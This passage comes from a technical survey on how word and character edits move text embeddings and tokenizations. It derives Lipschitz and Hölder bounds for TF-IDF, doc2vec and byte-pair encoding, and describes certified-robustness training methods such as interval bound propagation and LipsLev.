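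The proof also works if M is the largest distance between any replaced token and its replacement. If a learned table places "glad" close to "happy", replacing one with the other changes φ(x) only a little. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses a similar idea. "I am very glad to" and "I feel really happy to" differ in three of five words, but similar words should follow them, so the paper assumes a Hölder condition on functions of the vectors. The paper points out that this assumption restricts the functions only if the vocabulary grows, because on a finite vocabulary the condition always holds with some constant.

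### TF-IDF

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) ignores word order. Its vector has one coordinate for each word j in the vocabulary. That coordinate is m_j · v_j/T, where m_j is the number of times the word occurs in the text and v_j is a weight that is larger for rarer words. Catellier and colleagues take v_j to be the logarithm of the number of documents in a reference collection divided by the number that contain the word. If 10 of 1,000 documents contain "zeppelin", its weight is log 100, or about 4.6.

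They prove that

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ 4 · m_max · v_max · k/T,

where v_max is the largest weight and m_max is the count of the most frequent word in x. TF-IDF is therefore Lipschitz under Hamming distance, with a constant that usually shrinks as texts get longer. But if a text repeats a single word throughout, m_max equals T and the length cancels out.

A direct count shows that m_max is not needed. One replacement lowers one word's count by 1 and raises another's by 1, which moves the vector of counts by √(1² + 1²) = √2. By the triangle inequality, k replacements move it by at most √2 · k, and applying the weights and dividing by T gives

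‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ √2 · v_max · k/T.

For a review in which "the" occurs 12 times, this bound is about 34 times smaller than the first. It is also the best possible, because replacing k copies of one word with k copies of another attains it when both words have weight v_max.

Most programs then divide the TF-IDF vector by its own length, so that only its direction matters. For these normalised vectors, Catellier and colleagues prove a Hölder condition with exponent 1/2:

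distance ≤ 4 · √(m_max · v_max/v_min) · D^(1/4) · √(k/T).

Here v_min is the smallest weight of any word in x, and D is the number of different words. The result requires k ≤ ‖φ(x)‖/(4 · m_max · v_max), where φ(x) is the vector before normalisation. The proof computes φ(x) from counts, which is necessary because with frequencies the condition would not allow even one replacement. With counts it allows at most √(T/m_max)/4 replacements. If the most frequent word makes up a twentieth of the text, as "the" roughly does in English, the condition allows at most one replacement, however long the text is.

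The bound is in fact true for larger k as well, but only because it then exceeds 2, and two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. A simpler argument gives a more useful result. For any two nonzero vectors a and b, the normalised vectors are at most 2‖a − b‖/‖a‖ apart. If a and b are the weighted counts of x and y, then ‖a − b‖ is at most √2 · v_max · k, and Catellier and colleagues show that ‖a‖ is at least v_min · T/√D. So for every k,

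distance ≤ 2√2 · (v_max/v_min) · √D · k/T.

Suppose a review has 400 words, 200 of them distinct, the most frequent word occurs 20 times, and the largest weight is ten times the smallest. For one word replacement, the Hölder bound is 10.6 and the Lipschitz bound is 1.0. Normalised TF-IDF vectors have no negative entries, so they are never more than √2 apart, and only the Lipschitz bound is below this maximum. For two replacements, the Lipschitz bound is 2.0, which is also too large to be informative. Whenever the Hölder bound is below √2, the Lipschitz bound is smaller still, so the smaller exponent brings no advantage in this case.

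### doc2vec

There is no formula for the vector that doc2vec, also known as Paragraph Vector, assigns to a text. In training, the model learns to predict each word from the ν words on either side of it and a vector q that represents the whole document. (A simpler variant uses q alone.) For a new text, the program keeps the trained model fixed and searches for the q with which it best predicts the text's words. This q minimises

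F(q) + (α/2) · ‖q‖²,

where F(q) is the average, over all positions in the text, of −log of the probability that the model gives to the word there. The second term, with a small α > 0, ensures that there is only one minimiser. Replacing words turns F into another function G. The difficulty is that the minimisers of two similar functions can be far apart, just as a slight tilt can move the lowest point of a nearly flat valley a long way.

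Catellier and colleagues connect the two problems by a gradual transition. For each μ between 0 and 1, let q(μ) be the minimiser of

(1 − μ) · F(q) + μ · G(q) + (α/2) · ‖q‖²,

so that q(0) = φ(x) and q(1) = φ(y). The gradient is zero at a minimum. Differentiating this condition with respect to μ gives a differential equation for the path of q,

q′(μ) = −(H + αI)⁻¹ · (∇G − ∇F),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of (1 − μ)F + μG, which describes how strongly that function curves. F and G are averages over about T positions, and one replacement affects at most 2ν + 1 of them, so ∇G − ∇F is proportional to k/T. However, the curvature can shrink exponentially as q grows. The growing inverse could then drive q faster and faster, so that the standard estimates give no useful limit on how far it travels. Catellier and colleagues prove a new inequality to control this growth when few words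 change. They conclude that

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L · k/T, provided that k/T ≤ c.

The theorem also assumes two things about R, the matrix that turns q into one score per vocabulary word. First, R must not send any nonzero vector to zero, which the paper reports is true in its trained models. Second, each column of R must sum to zero, which can be done by subtracting the average row from every row.

Catellier and colleagues' explicit formula makes the threshold c too small for the theorem to apply to any real document with the settings used in their experiments. For their vocabulary of 18,416 words and window ν = 5, c is smaller than e^(−5,000,000), so a text would need more than e^(5,000,000) words for even a single replacement to satisfy the condition.

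A standard fact about convex functions avoids the threshold. As *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) states it, if a function curves at least as strongly as (α/2)‖q‖² everywhere and its gradient at some point has length at most ε, its minimiser lies within ε/α of that point. Apply this to G(q) + (α/2)‖q‖² at the point φ(x). Since φ(x) minimises the corresponding function for F, the gradient there is just ∇G − ∇F. Each affected position contributes at most 2√2 · σ/T to it, where σ is the largest factor by which R stretches a vector. It follows that

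‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ 2√2 · (2ν + 1) · (σ/α) · k/T

for every k. The constant grows as α shrinks, and Catellier and colleagues want to avoid such a dependence because α is small in practice. But their own L contains the vocabulary size and an exponential factor, so it need not be smaller. The same fact helps with another gap between theory and practice, which is that programs find the minimiser only approximately. If the search stops at a gradient of length ε, the resulting vector is within ε/α of the exact one.

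### Random replacements in film reviews

Catellier and colleagues also measured how much the vectors changed when they replaced words in IMDB film reviews. They took the first t words of a review, replaced five randomly chosen words with random words from the vocabulary, and recorded the largest change in the vector over several repetitions. As t grew, the change stayed within the predicted rates of 1/√t for normalised TF-IDF and 1/t for doc2vec. They then kept the review fixed and replaced k words, increasing k. The change grew no faster than √k for normalised TF-IDF and no faster than k for doc2vec, also as predicted. They trained three variants of doc2vec on 1,000 reviews for these tests, and a widely used implementation with a different output layer behaved similarly.

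The experiments support the rates for typical changes, but they can't confirm a worst-case bound, just as a failed attack can't. They cover only a few of the roughly 5 × 10³⁰ ways to replace five words in a 200-word review with words from a vocabulary of 18,416. With TF-IDF, for example, 25 random replacements mostly remove different words and insert different words, so they move the count vector by about √50 ≈ 7. Replacing 25 occurrences of one word with the same other word moves it by √2 · 25 ≈ 35. Random tests can therefore show changes that grow like √k in the number of replacements k, even when the worst case grows like k.

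The gap also appears in language models. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares replacing tokens at the same random positions with random tokens and with tokens selected to make the text as improbable as possible under the model. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, replacing 5% of the tokens with random ones raised the average negative log-likelihood per token (higher means less probable text) from 3.92 to 4.81, while the selected tokens raised it to 5.38. The selected tokens also had the larger effect in the five other models tested, and at a replacement rate of 30%. The figures for selected tokens are lower bounds on the worst case, because the positions were random and the attack tried only a shortlist of 50 tokens at each.

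A few tokens can have an unusually strong effect. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) identifies "sticky" tokens that distort the measured similarity of two sentences when someone inserts them repeatedly. One of them, "lucrarea", also shifted the similarity when it replaced other tokens in sentences from Wikipedia. Random draws from a large vocabulary would rarely include such a token, but an attacker can search for one.

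### From vectors to predictions

The bound for concatenation carries over to deeper models. Suppose a network takes the concatenated vector as input and its output changes by at most L times the Euclidean distance between inputs. If k tokens change, the input moves by at most M · √k, so

output change ≤ L · M · √k.

The whole model therefore satisfies the Hölder condition with exponent 1/2 and constant L · M under Hamming distance. For example, suppose the predicted class has a margin of 6, the margin changes by at most L = 2 times the input distance, and token vectors are at most M = 1.4 apart. The constant is then 2.8, and the prediction cannot change at Hamming distance k if 2.8 · √k < 6. This holds for k up to 4, since 2.8 · √4 = 5.6 and 2.8 · √5 ≈ 6.3. The weaker Lipschitz bound, 2.8 · k, would give a certified radius of only 2.

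If L = 2 is the constant of the whole list of scores, measured in Euclidean distance, rather than of the margin, the margin can change √2 times as fast. This is why the certificate that Brau and colleagues give for real inputs includes a factor of √2. The constant becomes about 3.96, and the radii fall to 2 with the Hölder bound and 1 with the Lipschitz bound.

For a network of linear layers and common activation functions, the product of the layers' constants is a valid L. The constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, meaning the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. Brau and colleagues warn that the product is usually far too large, which makes the radius small. (Attention layers need separate treatment, because their Euclidean constants can be unbounded.)

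Even an exact L can give a loose bound on text. A network that averages T token vectors has L = 1/√T, so the formula bounds the change in its output by M · √(k/T). But changing k of the vectors moves their average by at most M · k/T, which is a tenth of the first bound when one token in 100 changes. The formula is loose here because L is set by the worst possible movement of the long vector, whereas replacing one token moves only one block of it.

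The final result can also be unstable even when an edit moves the vector only slightly. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) examines models that place texts and images in a common space, so that a program can rank images by their distance from a query. It divides the change in the ranking by the distance between the query vectors before and after an edit. This ratio was highest for trivial edits, such as changes in punctuation or capital letters. Such disproportionate changes in the ranking can happen when several images are almost equally close to the query.

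### Insertions

All the bounds so far assume that the two texts have the same length. Concatenation needs this assumption because an insertion moves every later token into the next block. An insertion at the end of the text only fills one new block, but inserting a b at the front of a 100-token text ababab… changes the token at all 100 original positions. If the vectors for a and b are 1.4 apart, the concatenated vector moves by at least 1.4 · √100 = 14, compared with 1.4 for one substitution. In general, a single insertion can move it by M · √T or more, so under edit distance no constant works for every length. In the example with margin 6 and L = 2, the bound on the change in the network's output is at least 28 for this insertion, so it can't certify even one edit.

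Vectors made of counts don't have this problem. Inserting a word into a text of T words raises that word's count by 1 and changes the denominator of every frequency from T to T + 1, so the unnormalised TF-IDF vector moves by at most √2 · v_max/(T + 1). A deletion reverses this step, so unnormalised TF-IDF is Lipschitz under edit distance too, with a constant of about √2 · v_max/T for texts of around T words. The convexity argument for doc2vec also extends to insertions, because an inserted word affects only the predictions near it and slightly changes the weight of the others in the average.

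Counting words discards their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same vector. Counting *q-grams*, the runs of q consecutive symbols, keeps some of the order. *Estimating Sequence Similarity from Read Sets for Clustering Next-Generation Sequencing data* (2017) uses them to compare DNA fragments. For q = 3, one insertion or deletion changes the counts by at most 5 in total, and one substitution by at most 6, so the counts have a Lipschitz constant of at most 6 from edit distance to ℓ1 distance. Longer runs preserve more of the order but increase the constant, because each symbol belongs to up to q of them. Different sequences can still have the same counts, as abaab and aabab do for q = 2.

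### Newer embedding models

Current embedding models pass the token vectors through a transformer, a network that makes each token's vector depend on other tokens in the text. Replacing one token can therefore affect many blocks, so the simple counts no longer apply. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* for transformers that read from left to right and whose position information stays within a bounded range. For every tolerance ε there is a share δ such that changing at most that share of the tokens, but not the last one, moves the output by at most ε. Because the same δ works at every length, this is a real restriction, unlike ordinary continuity on texts. But the theorem covers only substitutions and gives no rate, whereas the bounds for TF-IDF and doc2vec are proportional to k/T.

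For insertions there are measurements. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted placeholder text into documents and compared the vectors by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. An insertion equal to 20% of the content had a much larger effect at the start than at the end, and its size depended on how the model represents positions:

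| Position method | Inserted at the start | Inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (one vector per position) | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary (rotation by position) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi (penalty by distance between tokens) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

For vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.819 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.60. An insertion at the start shifts every later token, as it does in a concatenation, but this can't fully explain the effect. Models with rotary encoding reacted most, even though their attention depends on the distance between tokens and not on their absolute positions. Lee and colleagues suspect the training data, since programs usually cut long texts at the end, which leaves more material in early positions.

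Whether 0.999 is a good result depends on what the vector is for. *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark for embedding models, sets a target similarity of 1/(1 + p) when the inserted irrelevant text is p times as long as the original. The target for the insertion above is about 0.8, so by this standard a vector that hardly moves is too insensitive. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with such targets, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored between 0.74 and 0.78 for insertions, and Google's gemini-embedding-001 between 0.70 and 0.72.

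*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) checks both requirements on individual texts. For each text, the user lists edits that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms, and edits that change it, such as adding "not". A program computes the farthest the vector moves under any edit in the first list and the least it moves under any edit in the second. An encoder that maps every text to the same vector has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but it fails this check because edits that change the meaning don't move the vector either. The program tries every listed edit, so it needs no general bound on the encoder, but its guarantee covers only those edits.

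## How far can one changed character change the tokens?

The vectorizer bounds above and some certificates for large language models measure a change to the input by the number of tokens replaced. To apply them to typing errors, which change characters, we need to know how many tokens one changed character can affect.

Suppose one character edit never moves the token sequence by more than K, measured by the edit distance between token sequences. By the one-edit rule, k character edits move it by at most k·K. A certificate for r token edits therefore also covers k character edits if k·K ≤ r, which gives a character radius of

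r/K, rounded down.

With K = 3, a token radius of 7 gives a character radius of 2, and a token radius of 2 gives a character radius of 0. A Lipschitz constant of C per token edit becomes C·K per character edit. The token certificate has to allow insertions and deletions, because a misspelled word often has a different number of tokens.

### Byte-pair encoding

K, the Lipschitz constant of the tokenizer, depends on how the tokenizer works. Most current language models use *byte-pair encoding*. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program learns such a tokenizer from a collection of texts. The program starts with single characters or bytes as tokens and counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token, then repeats the process. The result is an ordered list of merge rules.

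Take a tiny collection with "low" five times, "lower" three times and "her" twice. The pairs l+o and o+w both occur eight times. If ties go to the pair that comes first, the first rule makes "lo". Next, lo+w occurs eight times, so the second rule makes "low". After that, e+r is the most frequent pair with five occurrences, and then low+er with three. To tokenize a new word, the program splits it into characters and applies the four rules in order:

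| Rule | lower | lowar | lpwer |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | l o w e r | l o w a r | l p w e r |
| 1. l + o | lo w e r | lo w a r | l p w e r |
| 2. lo + w | low e r | low a r | l p w e r |
| 3. e + r | low er | low a r | l p w er |
| 4. low + er | lower | low a r | l p w er |

The correctly spelled word, "lower", is a single token. If an a replaces the e, rules 3 and 4 no longer apply, and three tokens remain: "low", "a" and "r". Turning the original sequence into this one takes one substitution and two insertions, so the one-character edit moves the token sequence by 3. Replacing the o instead moves it by 4.

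### Merge lists with a finite constant

Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, proves that K is finite if every rule that makes a token comes before every rule that uses it. The list above meets this ordering condition. For m rules, one inserted, deleted or substituted character then moves the token sequence by at most

(m + 1)(m + 2)/2.

In the proof, the tokenizer is a chain of m passes through the text, one per merge rule. It can finish applying each rule before starting the next because a merge creates a token that only later rules use. The Lipschitz constants of the passes multiply, and each pass turns a single token edit into at most three. For example, "a b" and "a c b" are one insertion apart, but the rule a+b turns the first into "ab" and leaves the second unchanged, so they end up three edits apart.

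Multiplying these constants gives 3^m, which is far too large. Nidhögg gets a much smaller bound by following both texts through all the passes together. At each stage, he divides the two token sequences into stretches that agree and stretches that differ. The weight of a differing stretch is the larger of its token counts in the two sequences. The total weight is at least the edit distance, because one can edit each differing stretch separately. Before the first pass, the only differing stretch has weight 1.

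If there are c differing stretches, there are c + 1 agreeing ones around them. In one pass, each agreeing stretch can lose at most one token to a differing stretch beside it, so the total weight grows by at most c + 1. A rule that joins two different tokens doesn't increase the number of differing stretches. A *self-pair* rule, which joins two copies of the same token, can add one. For example, the rule a+a turns aaaaaa into "aa aa aa". With a b inserted after the first letter, the same rule produces "a b aa aa a". The two results share "aa aa" in the middle but differ near the b and at the far end. Before the i-th pass there are therefore at most i differing stretches, and that pass adds at most i + 1 to the weight. The total after m passes is at most 1 + 2 + 3 + … + (m + 1), which is the bound above.

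Some rule lists amplify edits strongly. With the three rules a+a, aa+aa and aaaa+aaaa, seven a's become "aaaa aa a", while eight become a single token. The token lengths behave like binary digits, so adding one letter triggers a carry, as when 111 becomes 1000. With k such rules, one added letter can move the sequence by k. Nidhögg constructs more complex ordered lists of m rules for which one edit moves about m²/10 tokens. With 100 rules, this construction reaches 1,112 tokens, and the upper bound is 5,151. The worst case is therefore quadratic in the number of rules, although the exact factor is still open.

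Nidhögg checked every ordered list of up to five rules on two letters and found that the largest change for m rules is exactly 2m + 1. This formula fails at six rules, where one of his lists reaches 14, one more than the formula allows.

### Merge lists without a constant

If a rule makes a token that an earlier rule uses, the result depends on whether the program goes back to the earlier rule. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (2023) illustrates this with the rules ab+a and a+b, in that order, on the text abababab. A program that applies one rule as often as it can before choosing another produces "ab ab ab ab". A program that chooses the earliest applicable rule at every step produces "aba b aba b", because the first rule applies as soon as the second has made one "ab". Nidhögg tested Hugging Face's widely used tokenizers library and found that it gives the second method's results. The two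 methods agree on ordered lists, where no rule makes a token that an earlier rule uses.

Under the second method, a short list can have no finite constant at all. Nidhögg gives this example:

1. a + a → aa
2. a + b → ab
3. a + ab → aab
4. b + aab → baab
5. aab + b → aabb
6. aa + b → aab

Rule 6 makes "aab", which the earlier rules 4 and 5 use. In the text aabbaabb…, with n copies of aabb, rule 1 first turns every aa into one token. Then only rule 6 applies, and it makes "aab" in the first block. There is no free b before this token, so rule 4 cannot apply, and rule 5 joins the token to the b after it. The same happens in every block, which gives n "aabb" tokens.

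Adding a single b in front of the text changes how the blocks merge. After rule 6 makes the first "aab", a free b stands before it, and rule 4 takes precedence over rule 5. The result is "baab", which leaves the block's own last b free for the next block. The whole text becomes n tokens "baab" followed by one b. The old and new token sequences have no token in common, so they are n + 1 edits apart. Since n can be any number, no K works for all texts.

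The problem disappears if the program goes through the rules only once. It then produces "aab b aab b …", and putting a b in front of the text adds only one token. Nidhögg's proof of the quadratic bound uses the ordering condition only to show that the tokenizer makes one pass per rule. The bound therefore also holds for unordered lists if the program goes through them only once.

*Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) proposes reordering the rules in such lists so that a single run gives the same tokens as choosing a rule anew at every step. No reordering can do this for the six-rule list, because a single run always has a finite constant and the original tokenizer has no finite constant.

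Unordered lists can also have a finite constant. The rules aa+a and a+a, in that order, have a constant of 3 even if the program chooses anew at every step. Nidhögg gives a test for whether any merge list's constant is finite, which runs in time polynomial in the list's written length. GPT-2's list satisfies the ordering condition, and so do the lists he derives for OpenAI's later cl100k_base and o200k_base. The published list for Meta's Llama 3 does not, because one of its first rules joins a space to a token of three spaces, which only a later rule makes.

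### The bound for GPT-2

GPT-2 has 50,000 merge rules, so the general bound is 50,001 · 50,002/2 = 1,250,075,001 tokens for one edit. A sharper version uses the fact that only 244 of the rules are self-pairs. Without self-pairs there would be only one differing stretch, each pass would add at most 2 to the weight, and the total would be at most 2m + 1. A self-pair rule at position j can add one more stretch, which costs at most one extra token in each of the m − j later passes. For r self-pairs this gives at most

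2m + 1 + r·m − r(r + 1)/2,

which is 12,270,111 for m = 50,000 and r = 244.

Both figures are upper bounds, and both are too large to be informative for inputs of realistic length. Two token sequences are never further apart than the length of the longer one, so a bound of 12 million is informative only for texts with more than 12 million tokens. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) recorded contexts of up to about a million tokens in the traffic of coding agents. GPT-2's true constant may be far smaller. Nidhögg also has a method for computing exact constants, but its running time can grow exponentially with the constant and the length of the longest token.

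The calculation also leaves out GPT-2's *pre-tokenizer*, which cuts the text into pieces before the merge rules apply, such as runs of letters, digits or other symbols, each with at most one leading space. The rules then work on each piece separately, which limits how far a change can spread. If one letter of an eight-letter English word changes into another letter, the cuts stay where they were. The word and its leading space have nine characters, so they make up at most nine tokens before and after the edit, and the token sequence moves by at most 9. Edits that change the cuts can affect more than one piece, as when a deleted space joins two words.

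This limit depends on the text because pieces can have any length. For example, a million letters without a space form a single piece. A certificate for a particular text can use the lengths of its pieces, but it has to allow for edits that join them.

In other tokenizers, the cutting rules can spread a change. Zhang and Cao warn that rules for grouping digits and for handling spaces and line breaks can carry the effect of an edit arbitrarily far through the text. Suppose a pre-tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and every group is one token. The number 123456123456 becomes "123 456 123 456". Adding a 0 in front gives "012 345 612 345 6", which has no token in common with the first sequence, so the distance is 5. Repeating the pattern makes the distance arbitrarily large, so this cutting rule has no finite constant, though the distance stays small in texts whose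 numbers are short.

### Boundaries can move further than tokens

The boundaries between tokens can shift throughout a text even when the token sequence hardly changes. If the only merge rule is a+a, six a's become "aa aa aa" and seven become "aa aa aa a", which is one insertion away. But if the new a was added at the front, every token now covers different letters of the original text. The original second a was joined to the first and is now joined to the third. In a run of a million a's, adding one at the front would move every boundary, and the edit distance between the token sequences would still be 1.

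Nidhögg shows that in ordered merge lists, a letter added at the front can shift token boundaries without limit exactly when two copies of some token can still be adjacent when the rule that joins them is applied. In GPT-2's list, the first such rule is the 42nd, which joins two l's. In the lists for cl100k_base, o200k_base and Llama 3, it is the first rule, which joins two spaces. These results, too, are for the merge lists without the pre-tokenizer. If boundaries can shift only a limited distance, the edit distance between the token sequences is also limited, but the example shows that the converse is false.

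In GPT-2, appending text can change only the existing tokens that cover some of the last 129 bytes before the addition, however long the text is (an English letter is one byte). An edit in the middle of a text therefore doesn't change any token that ends at least 129 bytes before it.

Shifted boundaries do not affect a certificate under edit distance, because it depends only on the token sequence. They do matter to software that reuses tokens from an earlier version of a text. Zhang and Cao's program, for example, re-tokenizes a small window around newly appended text and keeps the old tokens only if it finds a boundary in that window that provably cannot have moved.

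### Average changes in real text

Random edits to ordinary text have much smaller effects than these worst cases. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* replaced each character by a random one with a probability of 10%, or deleted each word with the same probability, and compared the token sequences before and after. One character edit moved the sequence by 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, depending on the tokenizer, and one word deletion by 1.0 to 1.7. This fits the example of "lowar", in which one token gives way to three. The following table shows the total edit distance per token of the original text:

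| Tokenizer | 10% of words deleted | 10% of characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Byte-pair encoding (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The gap between the two columns overstates the difference between replacing one character and deleting one word. A text has several times as many characters as words, so replacing 10% of the characters takes many more edits than deleting 10% of the words. Per edit, the averages above differ by a factor of 1.6 to 3.7.

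The distance also depends on where the edits fall. The same paper replaced characters in blocks while keeping the total share of replaced characters fixed. With single characters, the distance was 0.73 per token, but with blocks of twelve it was only 0.36, because the same number of edits then damages fewer words. The bound k·K counts the full damage for every edit, so it is too high for edits that are close together, but it can be exact when they are far apart. In a text with many copies of "lower" separated by spaces, changing k of them to "lowar" moves the sequence by 3k. The tokenizer therefore satisfies no Hölder condition with an exponent below 1 on texts of arbitrary length.

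An average can't replace K in a certificate. If an average of 3 were used as K, a token radius of 6 would give a character radius of 2, but two errors like the one in "lpwer" move the sequence by 8. For a given text, a program can find the largest effect of a single edit by tokenizing every text one edit away. If that effect is at most r, the prediction is safe against any one character edit, but not necessarily against two.

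If each character is its own token, K is 1 and no conversion is needed. Networks that read characters directly can also have a known Lipschitz constant under edit distance. To test whether character tokens help in practice, *When Is Noise Response Universal?* trained the character-level model CANINE and three sub-word models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its original performance, while the others kept 49% to 55%. When words were missing instead, all four kept 85% to 90%. This suggests that CANINE's advantage comes from its tokens rather than greater general robustness. CANINE still lost 30% of its performance when characters were replaced, so a small K does not by itself make a model stable.

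The number of changed tokens also does not fully predict how a model reacts. The paper found that, at the same token distance, a word edit shifts a model's internal representation about three times as much as a character edit. Deleting a word removes its meaning, while a reader can often still recognise a misspelled word. The outputs of language models show a similar pattern. The paper compared their next-token probabilities before and after the edits using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The average for a panel of models was 0.30 with 10% of the characters replaced and 0.17 with 10% of the words deleted. The character edits thus changed more than six times as many tokens but had less than twice the effect on the output.

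A bound of C·K per character can therefore be very loose for typing errors. C has to cover the most damaging token edit, such as deleting "not", and multiplying by K counts each of the K token edits caused by a typing error as that damaging. But misspellings can also produce tokens that the model has had little training on. Sun and colleagues find that in some widely used tokenizers about 10% of the tokens are leftovers of the merging process, such as " includ" in the tokenizer of the Qwen models. In normal text, later rules almost always extend this token to " include" or " including", but a misspelling can leave it standing alone.

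## How can a network be trained with a known Lipschitz constant under edit distance?

Inserting a single character can change the answer of a well-trained classifier. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher) gives an example with a BERT model that sorts news by topic. The model assigned an item beginning "Elections in Spain" to world news with a probability that rounds to 1. Changing the first word to "E2lections" made the model assign the item to science and technology with a probability of 98.6%.

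Training a model on text with random errors can make it less sensitive to such errors. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, this training reduced the average Jensen–Shannon divergence caused by replacing 10% of the characters from 0.30 to 0.17. But we can't use an average to prove anything about a particular text. Brau and colleagues stress that a model can be hard to deceive even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier, by contrast, is easy to certify, but its certified radii may be tiny.

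Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method, LipsLev, limits the Lipschitz constant during training. Its networks read characters directly, so no tokenizer multiplies the effect of an edit. A single run then gives both a prediction and a certified radius.

### Interval bounds

Earlier work on text used *interval bound propagation*, a method developed for images that calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. For an image, the first limits are a small range around the brightness of each pixel. Each layer's limits are then calculated from those of the layer before, up to the final scores. For example, if u and v both lie between 0 and 1, then 2u − v lies between −1 and 2. If the lower limit for the predicted class is above the upper limits for all the others, no input within the starting ranges can change the prediction.

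Edits to text don't fit into such intervals. An insertion adds a vector to the sequence, so the numbers before and after the edit no longer correspond one to one. A substitution keeps the length fixed but can occur at any position, so the intervals at every position have to include the vectors of all characters that could appear there. If any character can replace any other, the intervals together allow every text of that length, even if the attacker may change only one character.

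Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, start with a smaller region. Let x be the concatenated vectors of the original text, and let p₁, …, p_M be those of all texts that one allowed substitution can produce. For up to δ substitutions, the region consists of all weighted averages of x and the points

x + δ · (p_m − x), for m = 1, …, M.

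A text with δ changes at different positions is the average of δ of these points, so the region contains it. The first layer applies a linear function followed by an increasing one, so each of its outputs reaches its maximum and minimum at these points. The program sends all M + 1 points through this layer, records the minimum and maximum of each output, and uses ordinary intervals for the later layers.

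They also use these limits in training. Part of the training loss is the usual one, and the rest is computed from the worst scores that the limits allow, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. To test the result, they allowed only typing errors that replace a character with one next to it on the keyboard. The following table shows accuracies on sentences from film reviews with up to three such errors:

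| Training | No errors | Under attack | Every error tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On adversarial examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Trying every combination of errors shows that the network trained on adversarial examples is far more fragile than the one trained with interval bounds, although it looks slightly better when tested only with an attack. For the third network, the attack found every text on which errors could make it fail.

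This method needs one pass through the first layer for each possible single edit. With keyboard errors, a film review sentence had at most 206 such edits and a news item at most 722. If any character may be inserted, deleted or substituted, a text of 240 characters over an alphabet of 70 has about 33,000 neighbours. Insertions and deletions also change the length of the first layer's output, so the intervals can only start after a layer that combines all positions into one vector. For such a text, the program therefore has to run most of a small network tens of thousands of times.

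### An edit distance for sequences of vectors

LipsLev avoids this search by bounding how much each layer can enlarge a change. This requires a distance between vector sequences that may differ in length. LipsLev uses the *ERP distance* (edit distance with real penalty), which Chen and Ng introduced in *On The Marriage of Lp-norms and Edit Distance* to compare time series. The ERP distance is the smallest total size of the edits that turn one sequence into the other, where replacing a vector a with b adds ‖a − b‖ to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector a adds ‖a‖.

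A program can compute it in the same way as edit distance. Suppose A ends in the vector a and B ends in b, and write A′ and B′ for the sequences without these last vectors. Then

d(A, B) = the minimum of d(A′, B) + ‖a‖, d(A, B′) + ‖b‖ and d(A′, B′) + ‖a − b‖.

The three terms correspond to a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. If one sequence is empty, the distance is the sum of the lengths of the other's vectors.

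For one-hot vectors, the ERP distance depends on the norm used to measure a vector's length. The *maximum norm* of a vector is the largest absolute value among its coordinates. In this norm, a one-hot vector has length 1 and two different ones are 1 apart, so every edit adds 1 and the ERP distance equals the edit distance. In the Euclidean norm, an insertion still adds 1, but a substitution adds √2.

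Inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the edit distance, since its length is 0. *On Recursive Edit Distance Kernels with Application to Time Series Classification* (2010) describes a more general version in which an inserted vector adds its distance from a fixed vector g. Chen and Ng recommend g = 0. This choice suits a network that sums the vectors of all positions, because extra zeros don't change the sum. But it means that two different sequences can be at distance 0, which causes a problem in the convolutional layers.

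### The constant, layer by layer

A LipsLev network turns each character into a vector and passes these vectors through one or more *convolutional layers*. Such a layer slides a window of q positions along the sequence. At position t it computes

ρ(K₁ · a_t + K₂ · a_(t+1) + … + K_q · a_(t+q−1)),

where a_t is the vector at position t and K₁, …, K_q are learned matrices. Together the matrices form the layer's *kernel*. Positions beyond either end of the text count as zero vectors. The function ρ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and has Lipschitz constant 1. *Sum pooling* then adds the vectors at all positions, and the score of each class y is the product of a weight vector w_y with this sum.

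Suppose someone substitutes one character. Its vector changes by at most M(E), the largest distance between two character vectors or the largest length of one, whichever is greater. (The length matters for insertions.) The character appears in q windows, once in each slot. In the window where it occupies slot j, the output changes by at most ‖K_j‖ · M(E), where ‖K_j‖ is the largest factor by which K_j stretches a vector. Added over all windows, the changes come to at most

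(‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖) · M(E).

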